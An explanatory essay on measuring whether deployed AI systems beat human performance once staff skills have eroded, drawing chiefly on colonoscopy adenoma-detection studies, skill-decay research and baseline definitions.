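# Evaluating AI Deployments After the Human Baseline Has Eroded

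## Comparing an AI system with the people who did the work before

Organisations usually justify adopting an AI system by claiming that it does better than their staff did without it, for example by finding more tumours or making fewer mistakes. The human baseline is the measured performance of people doing the work without the system. It is easiest to measure around the time of adoption, when the staff still work unaided every day. Some years later, they may be out of practice, their newest colleagues may never have done the job without the system, and the job may have changed. The claim that the system is "better than humans" then becomes ambiguous, and in some workplaces nobody can test it any more.

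Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, pass a camera through the large bowel and remove growths called adenomas before these can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland installed software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. If a manager at one of them asks now, five years later, whether the software beats the old way of working, some figures are available from the first months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how often 19 experienced doctors at the centres found at least one adenoma during an examination. Before the software arrived, they did so in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% on days without the software and, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*,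 25.3% on days with it.

Doctors using the software did 2.9 percentage points better than doctors with it switched off, and 3.1 points worse than doctors before anyone had it. With 650 to 800 examinations in each group, either gap could be due to chance. More examinations would not settle the manager's question, because the software would still look helpful or harmful depending on which human rate the manager compared it with. The manager could also measure the rates with the software on and off again next month, but the rate from before anyone had it exists only in records from 2021.

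### What goes into the comparison

Any such comparison needs an outcome measure, the quantity used to judge the work. In colonoscopy this is usually the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. Budzyń and colleagues also looked at two other measures. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that chance could explain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections to the study, describes this as difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection has some force, but advanced adenomas are rare, and the uncertainty around that result leaves room for a change of almost half in either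 direction.

The choice of measure mattered at least as much in Kenya. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics there, uses AI Consult, a tool in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reported a later trial at 16 of the clinics, which measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, an outcome closer to what patients care about. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD. The difference was well within chance, though the clinicians' decisions again improved. Treatment failed so rarely that even a trial of 9,691 patients could miss a modest benefit. Still,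 a manager who counted only errors would report a success, even though the trial detected no effect on treatment failure.

The comparator is the alternative against which the system is judged. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so "Does the software help?" has no definite answer until someone names the alternative. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the usefulness of an AI system as the change it makes to what a person can achieve, measured from either the person's ability before ever using the system or their unassisted ability at the time of the evaluation. In the Polish figures, these baselines are 28.4% and 22.4%, respectively. The paper ties the choice between them to whether the evaluator cares about lasting change or help in the moment. Other possible comparators include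 a required standard and the previous version of the software.

The comparison can use results for the AI system alone or for people working with it. Developers often test the system alone, on stored cases with known answers. In a clinic, however, a doctor sees the software's marks and decides what to do about them, so results for the system alone do not carry over to the doctor using it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two did alone, especially when the AI alone was better than the people alone.

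This is one reason a good test before launch does not settle whether a deployment works. Another is that results on old data may not hold up in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a widely deployed hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of cases despite strong internal validation. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), in which the US regulator of medical devices asked how to monitor AI after release, warns that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior" in changing clinical settings. Patients, clinical practice, workflow and users' habits all change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users may adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs, so the system itself can cause some of this change. Even a flawless trial in the month of launch only measures how well the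 system works at that time. Staff are then practised at working without the system and new to working with it, but five years later the reverse may be true.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Njeri, a Kenyan clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she caught a child's illness because AI Consult had double-checked her work. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Without the tool, she said, "That child would have just gone home." She may well be right, but this is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in the same case without the tool, and there is no record of such a visit to check it against.

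Statisticians handle this with the idea of potential outcomes. Every case has two of them, one with the system and one without, and the effect of the system on a case is the difference. In Holland's notation, for a case u:

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Here t stands for the treatment (someone handles the case with the system), c for the control (someone handles it without), and Y for the outcome measure. For Njeri's patient, the first term is a referral and a diagnosis, and the second is unobserved. Nobody can observe both values for the same case, even with better records. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. An evaluator can instead estimate the average difference over many cases, using some to learn the average with the system and others to learn the average without it. This estimate is sound only if the cases handled without the system fairly represent what would have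 happened to the others without it.

In a randomised trial, people working without the AI system are a fair stand-in for those who did the work before, because chance decides who gets the system. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers the tool and left 51 without it. The Polish centres were already part of a randomised trial of screening, in which the date of the examination determined whether the software ran, and the equipment switched it on or off automatically. If chance alone decides, patients with and without the system are otherwise alike on average, so neither the season nor the local mix of patients can favour one side.

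Randomly assigning patients does not control for the doctors' earlier use of AI. A meta-analysis of 20 earlier trials of colonoscopy software found that the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, raised the possibility in The ASCO Post that the unaided doctors in such trials were already worse than ordinary unaided doctors because they too had been working with AI. That would be carryover, an effect of using the system that persists when it is off. If he is right, part of the 8.1 points reflects a weakened control group.

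A before-and-after comparison uses outcomes from before the system arrived to estimate what would have happened later without it. Holland describes the two assumptions this requires. Temporal stability means that the result without the system would have been the same whenever one measured it. Causal transience means that the first condition has no lasting effect that alters the second measurement. Causal transience is a fairly safe assumption when people work without the system first and with it later. It is much more doubtful when an evaluator switches the system off after years of use to see how people manage, because they may be out of practice from having relied on it.

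The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a before-and-after result, so it depends on temporal stability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists a trend already under way, a different mix of patients and the time of year as rival explanations. Patients examined after the software arrived were younger (a median age of 59 against 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the study did not report withdrawal times (how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out), so differences in these cannot be adjusted for. The evidence on skill loss is also mixed, since Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling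 effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop among 13 doctors in Norway.

Neither method is enough for the Polish manager, because neither measures how well the doctors would perform today if the software had never been introduced. A new randomised trial in 2026 would give a clean estimate of what the software adds to the present staff, but five years of using it may have changed how well they work without it. A comparison with 2021 would use doctors who had not yet used the software, but it would also include the effects of every other change since then.

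### How the baseline erodes

A human baseline erodes when use of the system changes or removes the unaided performance an evaluator needs for comparison. Experienced staff may lose practice (deskilling), and newcomers may never acquire the skill (never-skilling). The organisation may also rearrange tasks around the system until nobody does the old job in its old form. Finally, unaided cases may stop occurring, which leaves nothing to measure even if staff could still do the work well. For example, a clinic that leaves the software on every day has no unaided examinations to count. The Polish centres avoided this problem in early 2022 because they repeatedly switched the software off for a trial.

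The worry about lost practice is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants in which an operator monitors automatic controls and takes over when they fail. She argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Newcomers cannot get this knowledge from classroom teaching alone, because it develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automation,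 which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

Lisanne Bainbridge's short paper "Ironies of Automation" argues from earlier studies of operators and does not measure how far skills had fallen in any particular plant. Her concern was safety rather than evaluation. But the operator who would take over from the machine is also the person whose performance an evaluator would measure as the human baseline, so lost practice weakens both the backup and the baseline. Bainbridge also noticed that automation changes the work, because designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hard part. A person's record on those remaining tasks is a poor guide to how well people once did the whole job.

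Progress in AI does not by itself erode the human baseline. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares that figure with 39% for the strongest GPT-4 baseline in late 2023 and about 94% for the leading model in 2026. The Forum acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but the models' improvement does not make the 65% a less accurate measurement of those experts. Likewise, if Penda Health replaced GPT-4o with a stronger model, it would need new figures for clinicians who use the tool, but the result for those who worked without it in 2025 would not change.

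The gap between aided and unaided work can widen because the software improves or because staff get worse at working without it. Both can happen at once in a workplace, and the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributed. In Poland, taking the raw rates at face value, the software had a 2.9-point advantage only because the unaided rate had dropped, yet a manager who tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement. If doctors had still been finding adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations, the aided rate would have been 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate.

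## Five baselines and the question each one answers

The manager of a Polish endoscopy centre who asks whether the software beats the doctors could have several decisions in mind, and each needs its own baseline.

| Baseline | Standard of comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI baseline | How well staff did the work before the system arrived | Was it right to adopt the system? |
| Present unaided baseline | How well today's staff would do with the system off | Should we switch it off now? |
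| Maintained-skill baseline | How well people would do today had they kept training and practising without the system | Should we have kept people in practice? |
| Previous-system baseline | How well the old system, or people using it, performed | Should we upgrade? |
| Fixed standard | A level of performance set in advance, whoever or whatever does the work | Is it good enough? |

The present unaided baseline is the right one for deciding whether to switch a system off, even if the system itself made the staff worse. A centre that turns its software off next Monday will have to rely on its doctors' current skills, whatever they could do in 2021. This baseline is a bad one for judging the original purchase, though, because any loss of unaided skill makes the system look more useful.

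The maintained-skill baseline can differ from the pre-AI baseline because patients, equipment and workloads change whether or not anyone adopts AI. Doctors who had never used the software might find more or fewer adenomas in 2026 than they did in 2021. Strictly speaking, judging the decision to adopt the software also requires this baseline, since the alternative to installing it in 2021 was to work without it until today. The pre-AI baseline can stand in for it when little else has changed. A centre where everyone uses the software cannot measure the maintained-skill baseline itself, so it has to look for similar doctors elsewhere who still work without AI.

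If the centre will use some software in any case, human performance is irrelevant to the decision to upgrade. In colonoscopy, the evidence for that decision is thin, and few trials have compared two products directly. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes two pooled analyses of 48 trials each. One found that two products improved the detection of sessile serrated lesions, growths that look different from adenomas and can also lead to cancer. The other found no clear improvement for any product.

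A fixed standard is attractive once the human baseline has gone because it needs no control group. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that American doctors have a target detection rate of 35%, while Poland has no target. The Polish centres' rate of 25.3% with the software on would miss the American target whatever their earlier rate was, although their patients may differ from American ones.

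Even this standard rests on human work from before such software came into use. The large studies that linked higher detection rates to fewer cancers date from 2010 and 2014. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) think the link probably exists because a high rate reflects a thorough inspection. Software that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough, so a rate of 35% with AI may protect patients less than the same rate without it.

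### Splitting the comparison

Let Y be the average result on the outcome measure. It depends on whether the AI is on or off, and on whether the people doing the work have yet to use the system (before) or have been using it for a while (after). The pre-AI baseline is then Y(off, before), the present unaided baseline is Y(off, after), and today's performance with the system is Y(on, after). Subtracting Y(off, after) and adding it back gives:

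Y(on, after) − Y(off, before) = [Y(on, after) − Y(off, after)] + [Y(off, after) − Y(off, before)]

In words:

(AI now minus humans before) = (AI now minus unaided humans now) + (unaided humans now minus humans before)

These differences are the net change, the current benefit and the unaided change. The net change equals the current benefit plus the unaided change, so it is negative whenever unaided performance has dropped by more than the system now adds. A hospital can therefore be right to leave a system on even if it is doing worse than before it bought the system.

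The fourth combination, Y(on, before), is how people perform when they first use the system. A trial at launch measures roughly Y(on, before) − Y(off, before). That difference matches the current benefit and the net change years later only if using the system has no lasting effect on how people work and nothing else has altered the results since.

The equation is plain arithmetic and holds for any three numbers. Whether the unaided change is the system's fault is a separate matter, because it mixes the effect of using the system with everything else that happened over the same period. Writing M for the maintained-skill baseline separates the two:

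Y(off, after) − Y(off, before) = [Y(off, after) − M] + [M − Y(off, before)]

The gap between Y(off, after) and M is the erosion the system caused. The gap between M and Y(off, before) is the effect of new patients, new equipment and whatever else would have changed anyway.

### The Polish figures

Budzyń and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in October 2025. The four centres installed the software, Olympus's ENDO-AID, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The researchers compared roughly three months before installation with three months after, ending on 9 March 2022. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. They also left out any doctor who had not worked in both periods. The remaining 19 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost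 28 years' experience.

Before the software arrived, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations). Afterwards, it was 22.4% without the software (145 of 648) and 25.3% with it (186 of 734). The 95% confidence intervals below come from these counts and show the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. They are approximate because they treat the examinations as independent, even though the same 19 doctors did them all.

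| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current benefit (AI now minus unaided now) | +2.9 | −1.5 to +7.5 |
| Unaided change (unaided now minus before) | −6.0 | −10.5 to −1.6 |
| Net change (AI now minus before) | −3.1 | −7.5 to +1.4 |

Only the unaided change is clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers would have needed about 3,200 examinations in each group, at least four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3 points.

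A net improvement of more than about 1.4 points over the old practice does not fit the data well, whereas the pooled trials had led people to expect 8.1 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex lowers the estimate slightly further. In an analysis of all 2,177 examinations, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma with the software on were 0.80 times the odds under the old practice, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02. From a starting rate of 28.4%, this corresponds to a rate of about 24%, with an interval of 20% to just under 29%.

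The current benefit and the unaided change also share a source of error, because both depend on the 648 examinations without the software. If these patients happened to have fewer adenomas than usual, the software would look more helpful than it is, and the doctors' decline would look worse by the same amount. If the doctors had found adenomas in 15 more of these patients, the current benefit would shrink to 0.6 points and the unaided change to −3.7. The net change would still be −3.1, because it does not use this group.

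### What else changed that winter

Anything that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter could distort the unaided change and the net change. The current benefit is less vulnerable to such distortion because the days with and without the software came from the same weeks.

The largest such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, could have lowered the detection rate. However, the researchers counted only diagnostic examinations. If many of the extra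 ones replaced screening examinations, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

I find the change in patients harder to dismiss.

The researchers could only partly adjust for patients' reasons for having an examination, because they did not know the reason for 35% of patients before installation and 40% after it. The detection rate fell in every group of patients with the same reason, but none of these falls was statistically significant. Zhou thinks differences between the patients before and after installation probably remain after the adjustments.

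Some of the pattern across centres may be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to be lower over the next three. The two centres with the highest rates before the software, 29.4% and 39.7%, fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points, more than the other two. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this as a sign that the best performers decline most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that luck could explain the pattern. But regression to the mean should also raise the rates of centres that started low, and the unaided rate fell at all four.

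The drop was also concentrated in a few doctors. The unaided rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall unaided rate would have been about 26.4%, a drop of 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and with so few examinations per doctor the difference may mean little. In an article on the website of The Hospitalist, Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, said his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset.

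The lack of blinding could distort the current benefit too. The doctors could see whether the software was running, and someone who expected it to help might have searched less carefully on the days without it. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Each had done only about 39 of the counted examinations with the software on. A change of habit would matter just as much to a patient examined that day, but it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

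The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which the detection rate leaves out. Davy van de Sande and colleagues asked hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, which would provide the two figures needed to calculate the current benefit. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions, described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

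### Looking for the same drop elsewhere

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues comes closest to repeating that study, although it counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm instead of an adenoma. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods.

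Their unaided change was therefore −1.1 points, with an interval of about −4.9 to +2.7. This overlaps the Polish interval, and a true loss of 2 to 4 points would fit both, so the gap between the two results could be due to chance, although they are usually described as conflicting. Another possible explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the effect fades once people stop using AI, the present unaided baseline depends on how long the system has been off. A centre that switches off for good might do badly at first and then recover.

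The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors went from 31.9% before the software to 39.5% with it and 36.3% without it afterwards. On the raw figures, their net change of +7.6 points consists of a current benefit of 3.2 and an unaided change of 4.4. But by the last phase they had also gained well over a year of ordinary experience, and after adjustment the unaided change almost disappeared. Trainees normally improve without any software, so the pre-AI baseline is a particularly poor substitute for their maintained-skill baseline, and a trainee whose unaided results stay level may still be less skilled than they would have been without the software.

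Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had the software, and the doctors worked both with and without it. After matching similar patients, the researchers compared 2,356 examinations with the software and 2,356 without it. Unaided detection did not decline over time, which suggests no lasting loss of skill, though the doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

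Henry and East read the same data less favorably. They pointed out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer without the software, and suggested that it might distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura, reports 16 cancers with the software and 31 without it (0.7% and 1.8%), and 72 and 79 high-grade adenomas (3.0% and 4.6%). The two groups had equal numbers of patients, so 72 against 79 is hardly a difference. The percentages would make sense as shares of all the adenomas found, a total that the software increases by adding small ones. The difference in cancers remains, but Okumura argues that these growths, about 2 cm across on average, were too large for the software to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed.

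Other researchers have measured only the net change, with mixed results. Gotkine (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection*, reported that 30 doctors at an Israeli centre found adenomas less often in the six months after the centre introduced the software than in the six months before. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reported that the adenoma detection rate of three doctors at a rural American centre rose from 30.1% to 35.8%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of American health records in which patients examined with AI had nearly half the rate of interval cancers, those that appear between one colonoscopy and the next, compared with earlier practice. Interval cancers matter far more to patients than the number of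 adenomas found. But all three studies compare results with the past, so anything else that improved in the meantime would make the software look better.

### Did the earlier trials have weakened control groups?

Mori's suggestion that earlier trials had weakened control groups matters because those trials are the main evidence that the software works. The 8.1-point gain probably comes from a pooled analysis of trials up to February 2023, which ACP's *Studies show mixed results for artificial intelligence during colonoscopies* (2023) summarises. Zhou describes a later analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, which found rates of 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

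If every control group in those 44 trials had declined by 6 points, as the Polish doctors did, the normal rate would have been 42.7% rather than 36.7%, and the software's gain would be only 2 points. If each group had instead lost about a fifth of its normal rate, the same proportion as in Poland, the normal rate would have been 46.6%, which is higher than the rate with the software. Such a decline could therefore account for most or all of the benefit.

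Testing this idea requires knowing how long the doctors in each trial had used AI and whether the same doctors treated both groups. Zhou objects that the idea is hard to support without examining each trial's design. If three months of AI use is enough to weaken unaided detection, as in Poland, then a longer trial in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI should show an inflated benefit. Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy in the community (AI-SEE)*, ran a trial for almost a year in American community practices, and it found no significant gain, according to The Hospitalist. This counts against a large and universal effect, but the software may have helped less there. The trials' records would allow a better test. If the idea is right, detection in the control group should start at its normal level and fall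 as the doctors gain experience with AI, which an average over the whole trial would hide.

Another approach is to use control doctors who don't have the software at all. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) did this in the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), where randomly selected facilities received the devices between October 2022 and February 2023. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 control facilities.

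The devices thus produced a gain of about 4.9 points over doctors who had kept working without them, so weakened control groups cannot fully explain the benefit in trials. The pooled trials found a larger gain of 8 points, but weakened control groups may not account for the difference, since the VA doctors were free to leave the devices off and already had high detection rates.

The control facilities also provide an estimate of the maintained-skill baseline, which Poland lacked. If the facilities with devices would otherwise have followed the same trend, their rate would have fallen from 50.7% to about 50.0%. The VA lacks the present unaided baseline, however, because nobody recorded which examinations used a device. If the doctors' unaided rate had not changed since installation, the current benefit would be 4.2 points. If it had fallen by 6 points, as in Poland, the current benefit would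 be 10.2 points. The published rates would be the same in either case, so Dominitz and colleagues leave open whether deskilling occurred.

They also compared doctors with a fixed standard, a detection rate of 40%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, among doctors who began below that rate, 55% reached it at facilities with devices and 20% reached it at control facilities. Regression to the mean would produce such gains at the control facilities even though the overall rate there fell slightly. Without the control group, a manager might have credited the software with all of the improvement.

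Based on these results and a survey of users, the VA decided to buy devices for all its facilities, about 155 endoscopy units that perform roughly 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Its doctors can now use AI everywhere, so researchers can no longer use the former control facilities to measure how well doctors perform when they have never had it.

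## How workers lose a skill or never acquire it

The VA could still measure how well its doctors detect adenomas without AI by switching the devices off for a few weeks. A lower detection rate than in 2022 could have several causes. Some doctors might be out of practice, newer ones might never have learned to search the bowel without help, and others might have the skill but look less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss. In many workplaces, such a test would also require staff to go back to tools and procedures they no longer know.

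| Cause of a low unaided score | Evidence that would point to it | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse (deskilling) | People regain their old level faster than they first learned it | Days to months of practice |
| Never-skilling | Newcomers trained with the system do worse than similar people trained without it | As long as proper training takes |
| Reduced effort or attention | Scores rise at once when people have a strong reason to do well | Days |
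| Unfamiliar tools or procedures | Scores rise after a short refresher on the tools | Hours to days |

The recovery times are rough expectations, but the differences between them affect how an evaluator should read the present unaided baseline. A hospital planning for a one-day software outage needs to know how staff perform on the first day, whatever the reason for a low score. A hospital considering dropping the software permanently needs to know how they would perform after a month. The first-day score overstates the software's value if staff do badly at first because of inattention or unfamiliar equipment, but the low score may last for years if many of them never learned the work.

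Never-skilling can affect even experienced workers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with much general experience may have a weak grasp of a particular illness. Software that always recognises that illness would take away the clinician's chance to learn it. The paper also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn to do the work wrongly by picking up a system's mistakes.

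### Automation bias lowers the other score

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers performance while the system is in use. In a study of prescribing described in *Beyond Time Saved*, clinicians gave up a correct initial judgement in about 5% of cases when software gave them wrong advice. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, point out that people stop showing this bias once they no longer have the system, but a lost skill does not come back so easily.

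Automation bias shrinks the current benefit of AI (staff performance with AI now minus their performance without it now), while lost skill enlarges it. If the two effects were the same size, the benefit would stay the same even though staff had become worse both with the system and without it.

Automation bias may also contribute to deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that each decision to defer to AI may be reasonable and efficient, but that many such decisions together gradually weaken the skill.

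### Telling the causes apart

One test is to have people work unaided for a while and record their results in order. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how an early researcher, Swift, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then practised again for 11 days. In experiments like this, people were usually below their old level after the break but relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it.

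A quick recovery suggests that people once had the skill, although practice might also correct inattention. The order of the results matters because people relearn during the test itself, and an average over two weeks of unaided work could hide a very poor first day. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, stresses the need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn.

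Rewards for accuracy can show whether people have a skill they are not fully using. If a bonus restores the old score at once, they still had the skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI and only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Rewards made them more accurate and more willing to suspend judgement, and the experimenters concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity".

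The result does not fully support that conclusion. The rewards helped whether or not people had AI, and those with AI still suspended judgement far less often. The experimenters had also made the AI's advice almost always wrong, and people could see that advice as they answered. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automation bias than about how people work once the AI is gone.

An evaluator can look for never-skilling by comparing newcomers who trained with the system to newcomers who trained without it, but it is hard to find two groups that are otherwise alike. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in how cohorts of competitive programmers practised that are consistent with practice with AI, but it does not conclude that AI caused them. Matching the groups on hours of training is not enough, because people can spend the same number of hours and learn different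 amounts, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out.

Eye tracking, which records where a person looks, can show which part of a visual task has gone wrong. A doctor who looks straight at a growth and moves on probably failed to recognize it, while one who never looks at that part of the screen failed to search it. Macnamara and colleagues cite research showing that automated systems can change how users scan a display and make them cross-check less, and these habits might persist after the system is removed. Eye tracking alone can't show whether a poor search comes from low effort or a forgotten routine, so it works best with a reward for accuracy.

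### How quickly unused skills fade

A widely cited meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. As Tatel reports, people who went less than a day without practice lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), while those who went a year or more lost 1.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would put an average performer below about 92% of the original group. However, only about four of the results (2%) came from gaps of more than a year, and about half came from gaps of a week or less.

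*Procedural skill retention and decay* draws on far more evidence, 1,344 results from 457 reports, though only for skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, or about one standard deviation over a year. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after 13 months. A worker who is out of practice may therefore keep up the pace while making more mistakes.

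These rates may not apply to people who work with AI. They are for skills that people had stopped using or used only occasionally, whereas a doctor with AI still examines patients every week and gives up only part of the work. They also measure loss from the level reached in initial training, and someone with decades of experience may forget more slowly. But Macnamara and colleagues argue that skills requiring a lot of thought fade faster than mainly physical ones, and AI often takes over the thinking.

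The Polish endoscopists' performance may have fallen quickly because they made less effort, rather than because they were out of practice. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the researchers' suggestion that AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they make decisions without it. Retesting the endoscopists with a strong incentive to do well could have shown whether reduced effort was the cause.

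### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its accountants had used conventional software to automate fixed asset management, which includes tracking how assets lose value and reporting this in the accounts and to the tax office. The accounting and tax figures can differ, and there is little official guidance, so accountants learn to reconcile them mainly through practice.

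The firm then withdrew the software to simplify its IT systems and moved the work to a less automated system. Accountants found they had forgotten how to do the job by hand, and the firm had them slowly relearn it by doing it.

The researchers discovered this by chance in November 2016, while interviewing staff about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling. One, whom the researchers call Sue, described "feeling uncertain regarding how one should carry out the task". The researchers eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers, the software's supplier and an outside expert.

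The case is good evidence that long reliance on a system can leave a firm unable to do routine work without it. But the evidence comes from what people remembered and reported, not from tests of their skill before and after. The accountants also had to use a different system, so some of their difficulty may have come from unfamiliar procedures. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* warns that real disruptions alone cannot show why people performed poorly, because a change of system can cause both the disruption and the poor performance.

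Some of the apparent forgetting may have been never-skilling. Another affected accountant, Amy, had been at the firm for eight years, so she had worked there for at most a little over a year before the software arrived. Unless she had learned the work elsewhere, she may have had little skill to lose.

### Learning something new with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a randomised trial with 52 software engineers. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

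According to Anthropic, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because the engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

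This trial measured how much people learned about something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show how much either group would have remembered a month later.

How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Shen and Tamkin grouped them by pattern of use. Twelve asked for explanations, with or without code, and their groups averaged 65% or more, about the same as the engineers without AI. Another twelve relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged less than 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

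The pilot studies are just as useful to anyone measuring an unaided baseline. In the first, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, after a stricter warning. In a later pilot, only 60% of the unaided group finished in time, and several got stuck on routine Python details unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about these details for the main trial. Without such hints, an employer testing staff might conclude that they could no longer program when they had only forgotten some syntax.

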